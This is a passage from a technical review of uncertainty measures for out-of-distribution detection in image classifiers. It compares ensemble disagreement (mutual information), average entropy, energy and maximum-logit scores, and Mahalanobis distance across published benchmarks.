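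The broadest recent comparison is by Hofman and colleagues, who presented the *probly* software package. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for CIFAR-10. They scored each method with the epistemic measure recommended in its own paper.

| Method | Near OOD, ImageNet | Far OOD, ImageNet | Near OOD, CIFAR-10 | Far OOD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
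| One network | 77.7% | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| One network with temperature scaling | 78.8% | 80.3% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 92.8% |

On ImageNet, the ensemble gained four points on far OOD images but less than one on near OOD images. Dividing a single network's logits by a constant helped slightly more on the near OOD images. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble gained more on near OOD images than on far ones. Ensemble methods took roughly 25 hours to train on ImageNet, compared with three for a single network.

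Of the eleven methods in the ImageNet comparison that represent uncertainty by a distribution over predictions, only the deep ensemble and the Laplace approximation beat the plain network on both near and far OOD images. The best results came from credal methods, which represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions. The strongest of these reached about 81% on near OOD images and 83% on far ones. Epistemic scores can therefore beat a single network, but they do not always do so.

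### Five networks on ImageNet-200

Xia and Bouganis tested disagreement more directly. They trained five ResNet-50 networks from different random starts on 200 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-200) and computed every score from the same networks. The nine OOD datasets ranged from related ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise. The table gives FPR@95, the share of OOD images that the detector accepts, for four of the datasets and the average over all nine. Energy is the smoothed version of the highest logit.

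| Score | Related ImageNet classes | Caltech-45 | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 82.3% | 64.0% | 70.8% | 59.2% | 62.1% |
| MI | 84.2% | 79.4% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 78.8% |
| Predictive entropy | 80.9% | 60.0% | 67.8% | 57.2% | 58.0% |
| Average entropy | 80.4% | 59.3% | 66.5% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Energy, one network | 82.6% | 54.3% | 62.2% | 46.2% | 47.7% |
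| Energy, averaged over the ensemble | 80.5% | 48.2% | 57.4% | 40.1% | 43.4% |

MI accepted nine in ten of the plant and animal photographs in iNaturalist, about 31 points more than the entropy of one network. Average entropy, the supposedly aleatoric part, did better than a single network. It also did slightly better than predictive entropy, which is average entropy plus MI, on all four of these datasets, so adding MI made detection slightly worse.

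MI looks less bad by AUROC. On iNaturalist it scored 82%, compared with 90% for one network's entropy, so it still ranked most pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images correctly. Its FPR@95 is so high because the 5% of familiar images with the most disagreement have higher MI than 90% of the iNaturalist photographs. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images therefore also accepts 90% of those photographs.

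Xia and Bouganis note that Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales had already found this weakness in 2021, when they reported poor results for MI at ImageNet scale. Malinin and Gales had themselves recommended measuring the spread of an ensemble three years earlier.

#### Why uncertain networks cannot disagree confidently

Xia and Bouganis explain the result with a case where both models are uncertain about an airplane. MI is large only if each model is confident and they contradict each other. If one model gives cat 70% and the other gives dog 70%, they predict different classes, but MI is only 0.08 nats, an eighth of its value for two models that disagree at 99%. When each model is uncertain about an unfamiliar image, they can disagree only a little. Xia and Bouganis write that MI fails because average entropy "is performing well".

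(Their text says at one point that average entropy is much lower on OOD data. That must be a slip, because both the argument and the results require it to be higher.)

With two classes this limit is strict. Predictive entropy cannot exceed $\log K$ for $K$ classes, so MI cannot exceed $\log K$ minus the average entropy. With 200 classes, networks could be uncertain and still disagree strongly. Five networks that each spread their probability evenly over a separate set of ten classes would have an average entropy of 2.3 nats and an MI of 1.61, the maximum for five members. Real networks evidently do not behave like this. When Xia and Bouganis plotted average entropy against MI, the OOD images with high average entropy had fairly low MI, which means that the networks were spreading their probability over much the same classes.

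They also compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average entropy. MI should be most useful here, because it could separate an ambiguous familiar image from an unfamiliar one that looks equally uncertain. But MI was distributed almost identically in the two groups, except on the Textures dataset, where it was slightly higher for the unfamiliar images. Mukhoti and colleagues' proposition about inconsistent softmax entropy assumes that an unfamiliar input has clearly more MI than a familiar one of similar predictive entropy. This assumption held for their toy data, but these plots suggest that it seldom holds for ImageNet photographs.

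#### The exception of ImageNet-O

MI was the best score on one of the nine datasets, ImageNet-O, which consists of OOD images that a trained ResNet classifies with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members of their ensemble were also individually confident on these images, which allowed their predictions to conflict. They mention a similar finding in machine translation, where measures of disagreement detected cases in which models confidently copied unfamiliar text instead of translating it.

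The selection puts softmax scores at a disadvantage, so the ImageNet-O result is weak evidence of how often MI would win on ordinary inputs. But it fits a pattern in the other results, where MI came closer to one network's entropy on the datasets where entropy did worse. On the related ImageNet classes, entropy had an AUROC of 78% and MI was 0.2 points behind. On Caltech-45 and OpenImage-O, where entropy reached 86%, MI trailed by two to three points, and on iNaturalist, where entropy reached 90%, it trailed by almost eight.

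Raina and Schmah's results suggest the same. MI was clearly the better score on digits, where the ordinary network's entropy did badly, and the worse one on CIFAR-10, where entropy did well. If the pattern is general, disagreement is a useful backup when individual networks are overconfident but otherwise a poor substitute for softmax entropy. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only a few comparisons and they use different kinds of ensemble.

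### Later comparisons

Aldomà and colleagues report that several later studies also found aleatoric scores better than epistemic ones at OOD detection when both come from the entropy decomposition. They cite Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) and Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025).

For their own test, they trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and ran them on a mix of 80% CIFAR-10 test images and 20% photographs of house numbers. They removed the most uncertain images step by step and measured accuracy on the rest. MI gave the weakest results, behind average entropy and MSP.

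This test favors aleatoric scores, because removing a CIFAR-10 image that the ensemble misclassifies raises accuracy just as removing an image of a house number does. As Turkoglu and colleagues observe, errors on familiar images come from both kinds of uncertainty, so a score that leaves out one kind is at a disadvantage. The result is stronger evidence about when to trust an answer than about how to detect unfamiliar inputs.

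Aldomà and colleagues also say that the house numbers did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the CIFAR-10 images. This seems to conflict with *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, where the MI of a five-network ensemble separated the same two datasets with an AUROC of 87%. The most likely explanation is that Aldomà and colleagues ordered the images by their entropy bounds, so they compared the MI of familiar and unfamiliar images with similar total uncertainty. MI can be higher for house numbers overall and still add little once total uncertainty is known, as in the ImageNet-200 plots.

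### Why ensembles still help

Ensembles usually detect OOD inputs better than single networks, and proponents of epistemic scores often attribute this to disagreement between the members. Xia and Bouganis offer a simpler explanation. Each network, combined with a score such as entropy, is a binary classifier that separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. The networks make different mistakes at this task, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes, as it does in ordinary classification.

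To make this precise, they rescale the score $U$ into a probability that the input is OOD, $P(\text{OOD} \mid x, \theta) = aU(x;\theta) + b$. Averaging scores is then the same as averaging probabilities. Since the negative logarithm is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} P(s \mid x, \theta_m)\right) \le -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \log P(s \mid x, \theta_m)$$

where $s$ is the correct answer, ID or OOD. The left side is the loss of the averaged detector and the right side is the average loss of its members. Suppose two networks give an airplane OOD probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, an average of 0.65, but the averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of only 0.51.

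The inequality guarantees only that the averaged detector is at least as good as its average member, not that it beats the best one. It also applies to log loss, not to AUROC or FPR@95. But if this explanation is right, any good detection score should improve when averaged over an ensemble, even if it has nothing to do with epistemic uncertainty. The energy score did improve, with its average FPR@95 falling from 47.7% for one network to 43.4% for the ensemble, the best result in the comparison.

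Disagreement still matters in this account, because averaging five identical networks would gain nothing. The networks need to make different errors, but they don't need to disagree more about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. The choice of score also mattered more than the number of networks. A detector using one network's energy accepted 47.7% of OOD images on average, while one using the best entropy score from all five networks accepted 57.5%.

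### Does epistemic uncertainty vanish with enough data?

Li and colleagues object that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty could fail to detect OOD inputs. With unlimited in-distribution data, they argue, the distribution over the model's parameters collapses to a point, so epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input. But an airplane is still OOD for a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, however many it has seen, so epistemic uncertainty and OOD status must be different things.

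To illustrate, they took fixed features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian linear layer to classify them as airplanes, dogs or trucks. They used a Laplace approximation for the distribution over the layer's weights. As the training set grew, this distribution narrowed, out-of-distribution detection got worse, and the results approached those of an ordinary linear layer.

The algebra for two classes shows why. Let $\phi$ be the features of an input and $f = w^{\top}\phi$ the difference between its two logits. With a Gaussian prior of precision $\lambda$ on the weights, the variance of $f$ after $n$ training examples is approximately

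$$\operatorname{Var}[f(\phi)] = \phi^{\top}\left(\lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}\right)^{-1}\phi$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$. Every direction in which the training features vary adds to the sum, so the variance in that direction shrinks toward zero.

Suppose two independent features have mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.01 in the training data, $\lambda$ is 1, and $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.1. After 10,000 examples, the variance of the weight is about 0.001 for the first feature and 0.09 for the second. After a million, these fall to 0.00001 and 0.001. With enough data, even the weight on a feature that barely varies is well determined. An airplane with an extreme value of the second feature then gets a precise prediction, although no training example resembled it. If the second feature were exactly zero in every training image, the variance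 of its weight would stay at 1 however many examples were added, but features learned from a thousand ImageNet classes are unlikely to be that inactive.

#### A vanishing score can still rank inputs

The collapse is less damaging than it sounds, because detection depends on ranking. For large $n$, the formula becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(\phi)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\phi^{\top} S^{-1} \phi, \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\,\phi\phi^{\top}\right]$$

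The factor $1/n$ is the same for every input, so it does not affect their order. The rest is a kind of squared distance in feature space, which is larger in directions where the training features vary less. In the example, even after a million images, the variance in the second direction is still a hundred times the variance in the first.

Li and colleagues plotted the MSP of the averaged prediction, which does lose the epistemic signal, because a tiny variance no longer lowers the confidence. MI keeps part of it. For small variances,

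$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\operatorname{Var}[f(\phi)]$$

so MI is roughly the feature-space distance multiplied by a term for ambiguity. With the same variance, an input predicted at 50% gets 25 times the MI of one predicted at 99%. An unfamiliar input far from the decision boundary can therefore still have a low MI, but for a different reason than the lack of remaining epistemic uncertainty.

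The singular value ensembles' MI, for example, was small but usable. It averaged 0.007 on familiar images and 0.026 on OOD ones, about a fourteenth of the values for separately trained networks, but its AUROC was almost the same for the two ensembles, 82.7% and 82.5%.

#### Models that can change outside the data

The claim of total collapse also depends on the fixed linear layer, where the same weights determine predictions on dogs, trucks and every other input. A more flexible network can have parts that no training example activates. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit computes $\max(0, x_2 - 5)$, and $x_2$ never exceeds 5 in the training distribution. The unit outputs zero for every training example, so its outgoing weight remains unconstrained however much data we draw from that distribution. Networks that differ only in that weight fit the data equally well and can disagree wherever $x_2$ is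 above 5.

Unlimited data would then narrow the possible models to those that agree on the training distribution, but epistemic uncertainty could remain outside it. How much remains depends on the prior and the architecture, because more training data would not reduce it. A Bayesian neural network with a narrow prior on its weights would be almost certain about inputs it had never seen.

Networks built from GELU units compute analytic functions, and two analytic functions that are equal throughout an open region are equal everywhere. If the training inputs filled such a region, knowing the class probabilities exactly there would determine them everywhere else. Natural images probably don't fill any open region of pixel space, so this may never apply to them. With finite data, two GELU networks can also agree closely on the training images and still diverge elsewhere.

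The objection holds for flexible models when the unfamiliar input has positive density under the training distribution. In the two-Gaussian example, the density is positive everywhere, so a flexible enough model with unlimited data would learn the class probabilities at (2, 10) as exactly as at the center of the right-hand class. Its epistemic uncertainty would be zero at both points, although (2, 10) would still be atypical. Li and colleagues are therefore right that epistemic uncertainty and outlyingness are different quantities, even though their linear example exaggerates how completely epistemic uncertainty has to disappear.

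They go further and say that epistemic methods get worse at detection as in-distribution data accumulate. Raina and Schmah found the opposite on digits, where the average AUROC of MI rose from 87% with 500 training images to 90% with 1,000 and 95% with 5,000. More data made the sampled networks agree on ordinary digits, but they apparently still disagreed about clothing and foreign characters. Five thousand images are far from unlimited data, but many practical classifiers are trained on no more than that.

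## Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be measured separately

Anyone who prefers epistemic scores to aleatoric ones needs estimates that distinguish the two. Predictive entropy is the sum of average entropy, which is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information (MI), which is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. But an ensemble computes both from the same few predictions, and in practice they tend to rise and fall together.

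### Nineteen methods compared

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested nineteen ways of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10, and all but one of them on ImageNet. Twelve of the nineteen, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, produce a distribution over class probabilities, so the entropy decomposition applies to them. On ImageNet, every method started from a pretrained ResNet-50, and the researchers averaged the results over five random seeds.

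On ImageNet, the rank correlation between average entropy and mutual information was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two scores put the images in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

The two kinds of uncertainty should correlate somewhat, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training set, so models also know less about them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues used images that several people had labeled and treated the entropy of those labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty. The rank correlation between this entropy and the models' disagreement was at most 0.45. Ties in the human labels lower that figure somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap between it and the correlation of 0.78 or more between the models' two uncertainty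 estimates.

The formulas also explain part of the correlation between the two scores. With two classes, even if an ensemble's logits varied by the same small amount for every input, both scores would be highest near a prediction of 50%, so they would be correlated.

Scores can be highly correlated and still perform differently as detectors. Rank correlation depends on all the images, whereas FPR@95 depends heavily on the few familiar images with the highest scores. In Xia and Bouganis's experiment, for example, the detector using MI accepted far more of the iNaturalist photographs than the one using average entropy.

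Mucsányi and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, at the second of five levels of severity. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, did best. But it was also the only method trained to recognize corruptions of that severity, and its advantage disappeared at level three. Among the methods that decompose uncertainty, average entropy almost always detected the corrupted images better than MI. Dropout was a partial exception, because MI was its best score at the mildest level but fell behind average entropy from level three onward.

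The corrupted images still belong to the training classes, so this is a covariate shift. Blur also removes information about the label, which should raise the true aleatoric uncertainty and, with it, average entropy. This is therefore weaker evidence about images from new classes than Xia and Bouganis's result, though both favor average entropy.

Later work also suggests this. Aldomà and colleagues found that MI rose steadily with average entropy in their five-network CIFAR-10 ensemble. At a given average entropy, MI was lower when the test set contained more house numbers, whereas a measure of unfamiliarity would be expected to be higher. They also cite a 2026 study by de Jong and colleagues as evidence that the two estimates rarely separate cleanly.

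Hofman and colleagues give an example where the separation did work. They ran a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on a stream of data that abruptly moved to a new region with noisy labels. Epistemic uncertainty jumped and then fell as the forest learned about the region, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed high. They used this one stream to illustrate their software, not as a benchmark.

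### True aleatoric uncertainty and average entropy

True aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of $p(y \mid x)$, which depends on the data source and not on any model. Average entropy is a model's estimate of it, and that estimate is unreliable for inputs where the model's epistemic uncertainty is high.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) repeats the example of a weather forecaster who may be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from very little data. In the second case, the true chance could be close to zero or well above 20%, so the forecaster's estimate of the randomness is as uncertain as the forecast.

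Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied this problem using a model that learns a coin's bias by exact Bayesian updating. Suppose the model starts by treating every bias as equally likely. The table gives its scores, in bits, for a fair coin that lands heads exactly half the time and for a coin with two heads.

| Coin | Flips seen | Average entropy | MI | True aleatoric uncertainty |
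|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Fair | 10 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Fair | 100 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 1 |
| Two-headed | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Two-headed | 10 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Two-headed | 100 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0 |

Before the first flip, the model has no data to distinguish the coins, so it estimates 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty for both. But the uncertainty about the fair coin is entirely aleatoric, while the uncertainty about the two-headed coin is entirely epistemic. The estimates become accurate only with more flips.

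The figure of 0.72 bits is the average true entropy of coins drawn from a box in which every bias is equally common. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove more generally that, under suitable assumptions, average entropy is the model's best estimate, by squared error, of the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and MI is its best estimate of the reduction. But the estimate can be far off for any particular coin, and it is right on average only if the model's prior matches the mix of biases in the box.

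Their broader complaint is that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, average entropy, or the entropy left after unlimited data. "Epistemic" can refer to mutual information, uncertainty about the parameters, or the drop in entropy that unlimited data would bring. The quantities that share a name are equal only in special cases.

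Bickford Smith and colleagues trace much of the confusion to an influential 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal, which states that "Aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for out-of-data examples". They call this statement misleading. It is close to step 3 of the conventional argument.

### Whether mutual information measures ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, listed properties that good uncertainty measures should have and checked whether entropy-based measures have them. One property is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing.

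Mutual information (MI) fails this test. A learner who considers every bias of a coin equally likely has an MI of 0.28 bits. A learner who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails has the maximum MI of 1 bit, despite knowing more. This example is the basis for the view, mentioned at the start of this report, that MI measures conflict more than ignorance.

They also hold that epistemic uncertainty should not change when the range of plausible probabilities moves without widening. Mutual information (MI) does not meet this condition. It is 0.04 bits if a learner considers every probability between 30% and 70% equally likely, but 0.07 bits if the range is 60% to 100%. This objection is less convincing, because equal differences in probability are not equally important. Moving from 98% to 100% removes all doubt about the outcome, while moving from 50% to 52% barely reduces it.

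A third criticism is that total uncertainty should not be treated as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even for a fair coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that, even with ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty, the difference can at best be a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

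(They further claim that MI can fail to rise when beliefs spread out around the same mean. This appears to be a mistake. Entropy is a concave function, so such a spread always lowers average entropy and raises MI, and the example they give changes the mean.)

Their experiments show the coin problem in trained networks. They trained ensembles and Laplace approximations on between 1% and 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The randomness of the labels stayed the same, but in three of the four cases average entropy started high and fell as the training set grew, so it had evidently included some epistemic uncertainty.

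In another experiment, the researchers trained the networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on near-squares and irregular polygons. For near-squares, average entropy rose in the ensemble, roughly as the researchers expected, whereas under the Laplace approximation most of the uncertainty was MI. For polygons, both scores rose in the ensemble, but almost only MI rose under the Laplace approximation. The training set had kept the two classes well apart, so near-squares were both ambiguous and unfamiliar, and either result for them is defensible. Still, the two standard methods divided the uncertainty differently for the same images.

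#### A defense based on losses

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* defends the additive split, although its three authors had also co-written the critique with Wimmer. As the previous section explained, they treat MI as the log loss a learner expects to save by finding out the true probabilities. On that definition, the result for the two learners makes sense. The learner who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails could predict every flip after finding out which, so it expects to save a full bit. The other would usually still face a biased coin whose flips it couldn't predict with certainty, so it expects to save less. MI is then a sound measure of what the information is worth to a learner whose beliefs are reasonable, but the definition doesn't guarantee that an ensemble's beliefs about an unfamiliar input are reasonable.

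### Which data would reduce the uncertainty

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove, conflicts with the use of mutual information.

Young's example has two kinds of input. Labels of the first kind are fair coin flips, while labels of the second kind all equal one hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The training data include only the first kind. For an input of the second kind, MI is 1 bit and average entropy is zero, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. A single label of the second kind would reduce MI to zero, but it stays at 1 bit even after a million training labels because they carry no information about the hidden bit.

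Young therefore distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data of a different kind would reduce. When a cat-or-dog classifier is shown an airplane, its uncertainty can be of the third kind, since more images of cats and dogs may not settle what the network should do with the airplane.

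Young also proves that an ensemble's disagreement can be unrelated in size to the true MI. Networks that all learn the ideal average prediction agree perfectly, even where the true MI is high. In a second setting, where each network fits one fixed dataset exactly, the variance of their predictions at an input $x_\star$ is

$$\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x_\star \rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the input that lies in directions absent from the training data. The amount of disagreement therefore depends on a training setting. This is less damaging for detection than for measurement, because $\alpha$ is the same for every input and does not affect their order. What remains is a measure of how much of the input is new.

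### Proposed replacements

Bickford Smith and colleagues would drop the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and start from a decision. The user specifies a loss, and uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action. With squared error this gives variance, and with log loss it gives entropy. How much of this uncertainty can be reduced depends on a stated plan for collecting data. They advise estimating the benefit of a realistic amount of new data rather than an infinite amount.

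Aldomà and colleagues keep both terms and add a third, domain uncertainty, for how plausible the input is under $p(x)$. When they added an oracle for this quantity to their test on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, it ranked images for rejection much better than class probabilities alone did. No such oracle exists in practice, so the result shows only the potential gain, and they acknowledge that estimating $p(x)$ for images is very difficult.

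Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using a different method to estimate each kind of uncertainty. The Mahalanobis score was almost unrelated to disagreement between human annotators, and its rank correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was 0.15. Mukhoti and colleagues' method also uses separate scores, but its AUROC of 67.5% was the lowest in the benchmark's detection test, so separating the scores does not guarantee that either is good.

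### Average entropy on unfamiliar inputs

An input unlike anything in the training set resembles a coin that nobody has flipped. The model has only its prior, which determines how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. In each row below, the model has seen no flips and predicts heads with a probability of 50%.

| Prior belief about the coin | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|
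| Probably close to fair, Beta(10, 10) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Every bias equally likely | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Probably close to always heads or always tails, Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.19 | 0.81 |

In an ensemble, how the networks extrapolate plays the role of the prior. If each network is unsure about an airplane, average entropy is high, but this reflects ignorance rather than competition between classes. If the networks extrapolate confidently, average entropy is low, but this doesn't show that airplanes are easy to classify. Average entropy may also have no true value to be compared with, since $p(y \mid x)$ is undefined for inputs that the training distribution never produces.

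Step 3 of the conventional argument, that aleatoric uncertainty is high where classes compete and not where data are absent, is therefore true of the ideal quantity but not of average entropy. If every bias is equally likely at first, average entropy is 0.72 bits for an unflipped coin and 0.07 bits for a two-headed coin after 100 flips. A detector based on average entropy would correctly rank the unflipped coin as less familiar than the two-headed one. But it would wrongly rank a fair coin, which has 0.99 bits after 100 flips, as less familiar than the unflipped coin. This is the error that the objection to softmax scores predicts.

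MI is higher for the unflipped coin than for either of the others, and would be under any of the three priors. But the coin model uses exact Bayesian updating over every possible bias. An ensemble of five networks includes only five functions, so its MI for an airplane can be low, as in the previous section's examples.

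## Scores from logits, feature distance and density

MSP, softmax entropy and mutual information all start from class probabilities, and the softmax discards part of the logits when it computes them. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier gives one photograph the logits (10, 5) and another the logits (3, −2). Both pairs differ by 5, so both photographs get an MSP of 99.3%. If familiar photographs tend to have larger logits, a detector could do better by using the logits directly. Other detectors use neither softmax scores nor logits, and instead measure where an input lies in feature space.

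### Maximum logit and energy

The simplest logit score is the maximum logit, which is 10 for the first photograph and 3 for the second. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

High energy counts as a sign of an OOD input. The two photographs have energies of −10.007 and −3.007. With $K$ classes, the sum is at least its largest term and at most $K$ times that term, so

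$$z_{\max} \le -E(x) \le z_{\max} + \log K$$

When one class dominates, energy is practically the maximum logit with its sign reversed.

The logarithm of MSP equals $z_{\max} + E(x)$. Liu and colleagues point out that familiar inputs tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy, so the two partly cancel in this sum. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

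The maximum logit has a slightly different history. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), it grew out of attempts to explain ODIN, an earlier detector that applies temperature scaling before computing MSP. For a large temperature $T$,

$$\text{MSP} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. A very high temperature therefore makes MSP rank inputs by how far the largest logit exceeds the average, and researchers went on to use the largest logit itself.

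Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six OOD datasets and found that using energy instead of MSP lowered the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the house-number dataset and Textures, energy had a better FPR@95 than MSP but a lower AUROC, so much of the gain was specific to the 95% threshold.

Newer results also depend on the data. Li and colleagues found that the maximum logit had a lower FPR@95 than MSP on Textures for all 14 of their ImageNet models. On ImageNet-OOD, it was worse than MSP for all four ResNets (80% against 77% for ResNet-50) but much better for the largest vision transformer (45% against 56%). Shoeb and colleagues used a large pretrained network to compare the maximum logit with softmax entropy for detecting obstacles on roads. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which suits cases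 where OOD pixels are rare. On one benchmark, the maximum logit scored 60% and softmax entropy scored 37%. On the other, both scored 43%.

### When logit size carries information

Liu and colleagues describe energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs. The training loss does not guarantee this, because it depends only on the softmax output. Adding any function $c(x)$ to all the logits leaves the loss unchanged but can give the energy any value.

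In the two-Gaussian example, two perfect classifiers can have identical class probabilities but different logits. One uses the logits $-2x_1$ and $2x_1$. The other uses the log joint density $\log p(x,y)$ as the logit for each class, so its energy is $-\log p(x)$.

| Point | MSP | Energy with logits ±2x₁ | Energy with log joint densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| (2, 0) | 0.9997 | −4.0 | 2.5 |
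| (2, 10) | 0.9997 | −4.0 | 52.5 |
| (10, 0) | Almost 1 | −20.0 | 34.5 |

The first classifier's energy ranks the points exactly as MSP does and makes (10, 0) look the most familiar. The second classifier's energy is a perfect density score. More data would not favor either classifier.

Gradient descent partly constrains the average logit. For one training example with label $y$ and features $h$, the gradient for the last-layer weights of class $k$ is $(p_k - 1)\,h$ if $k = y$ and $p_k h$ otherwise. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the classes' weight vectors. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks the weights, pulls this average toward zero. The average logit therefore tends to stay small.

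If the logits of a two-class network average exactly zero, they are $g/2$ and $-g/2$, where $g$ is the gap between them. Energy, maximum logit and MSP then rank inputs identically, so a pair like (10, 5) and (3, −2) should be rare in practice. With three classes, the logits (5, 0, −5) and (3.8, −1.9, −1.9) both average zero and give an MSP of 99.3%, but their maximum logits differ. The scores can disagree more when there are more classes.

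Logit size also reflects the size of the features. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images often produce smaller activations in the later layers, which brings the logits closer together. This barely changes MSP when it is near 1. In a two-class network, shrinking the gap between the logits from 20 to 10 lowers MSP by less than 0.01 percentage points but halves the maximum logit. Along the rays in Hein's theorem, however, the activations grow, so the input looks increasingly familiar by its logit scores.

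Training can also set the logit size deliberately. Liu and colleagues added a loss term that penalizes high energy on familiar images and low energy on example outliers. The average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure, which trained the network to give the same outliers uniform class probabilities.

### Mahalanobis distance

For Gaussian classes, we can write down exactly what the softmax discards. Suppose the features $h$ of class $k$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$, and all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$. If $\pi_k$ is the share of inputs in class $k$, then up to a constant

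$$\log p(h, k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k + \log \pi_k$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. It is also quadratic, and the last layer of a classifier computes only linear functions of the features. A classifier can therefore output perfect class probabilities without computing the term that grows with distance from the data.

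Mahalanobis distance restores it. The detector computes the mean feature vector of each class and a shared covariance from the training set, then scores an input by its distance from the nearest class:

$$d(h) = \min_k\; (h - \mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu_k)$$

The inverse covariance scales each displacement relative to the usual spread of the features. A one-unit displacement adds 1 to the score in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but 100 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the two-Gaussian example, the score is 0 at (2, 0), 4 at (0, 0) and 100 at (2, 10), so the detector ranks these points correctly, while MSP does not.

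Liu and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance outperformed energy on CIFAR-100, with an average FPR@95 of 54% against 74%. On CIFAR-10, it had a better AUROC but a worse FPR@95. The version of Mahalanobis distance they used needed tuning, sometimes with additional data, while energy needed no tuning.

Recent work focuses on making the distance more reliable across networks. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that performance varies widely with the pretraining data and the way a network was fine-tuned. One popular variant, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length first, which *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes as removing the score's dependence on feature size. Janiak and colleagues generalize this to

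$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0$ the features stay as they are, and with $\beta = 1$ they all have length 1. Choosing $\beta$ from the geometry of the familiar data alone usually worked better than a fixed value. So whether feature length helps depends on the network, as it does for the logit scores.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

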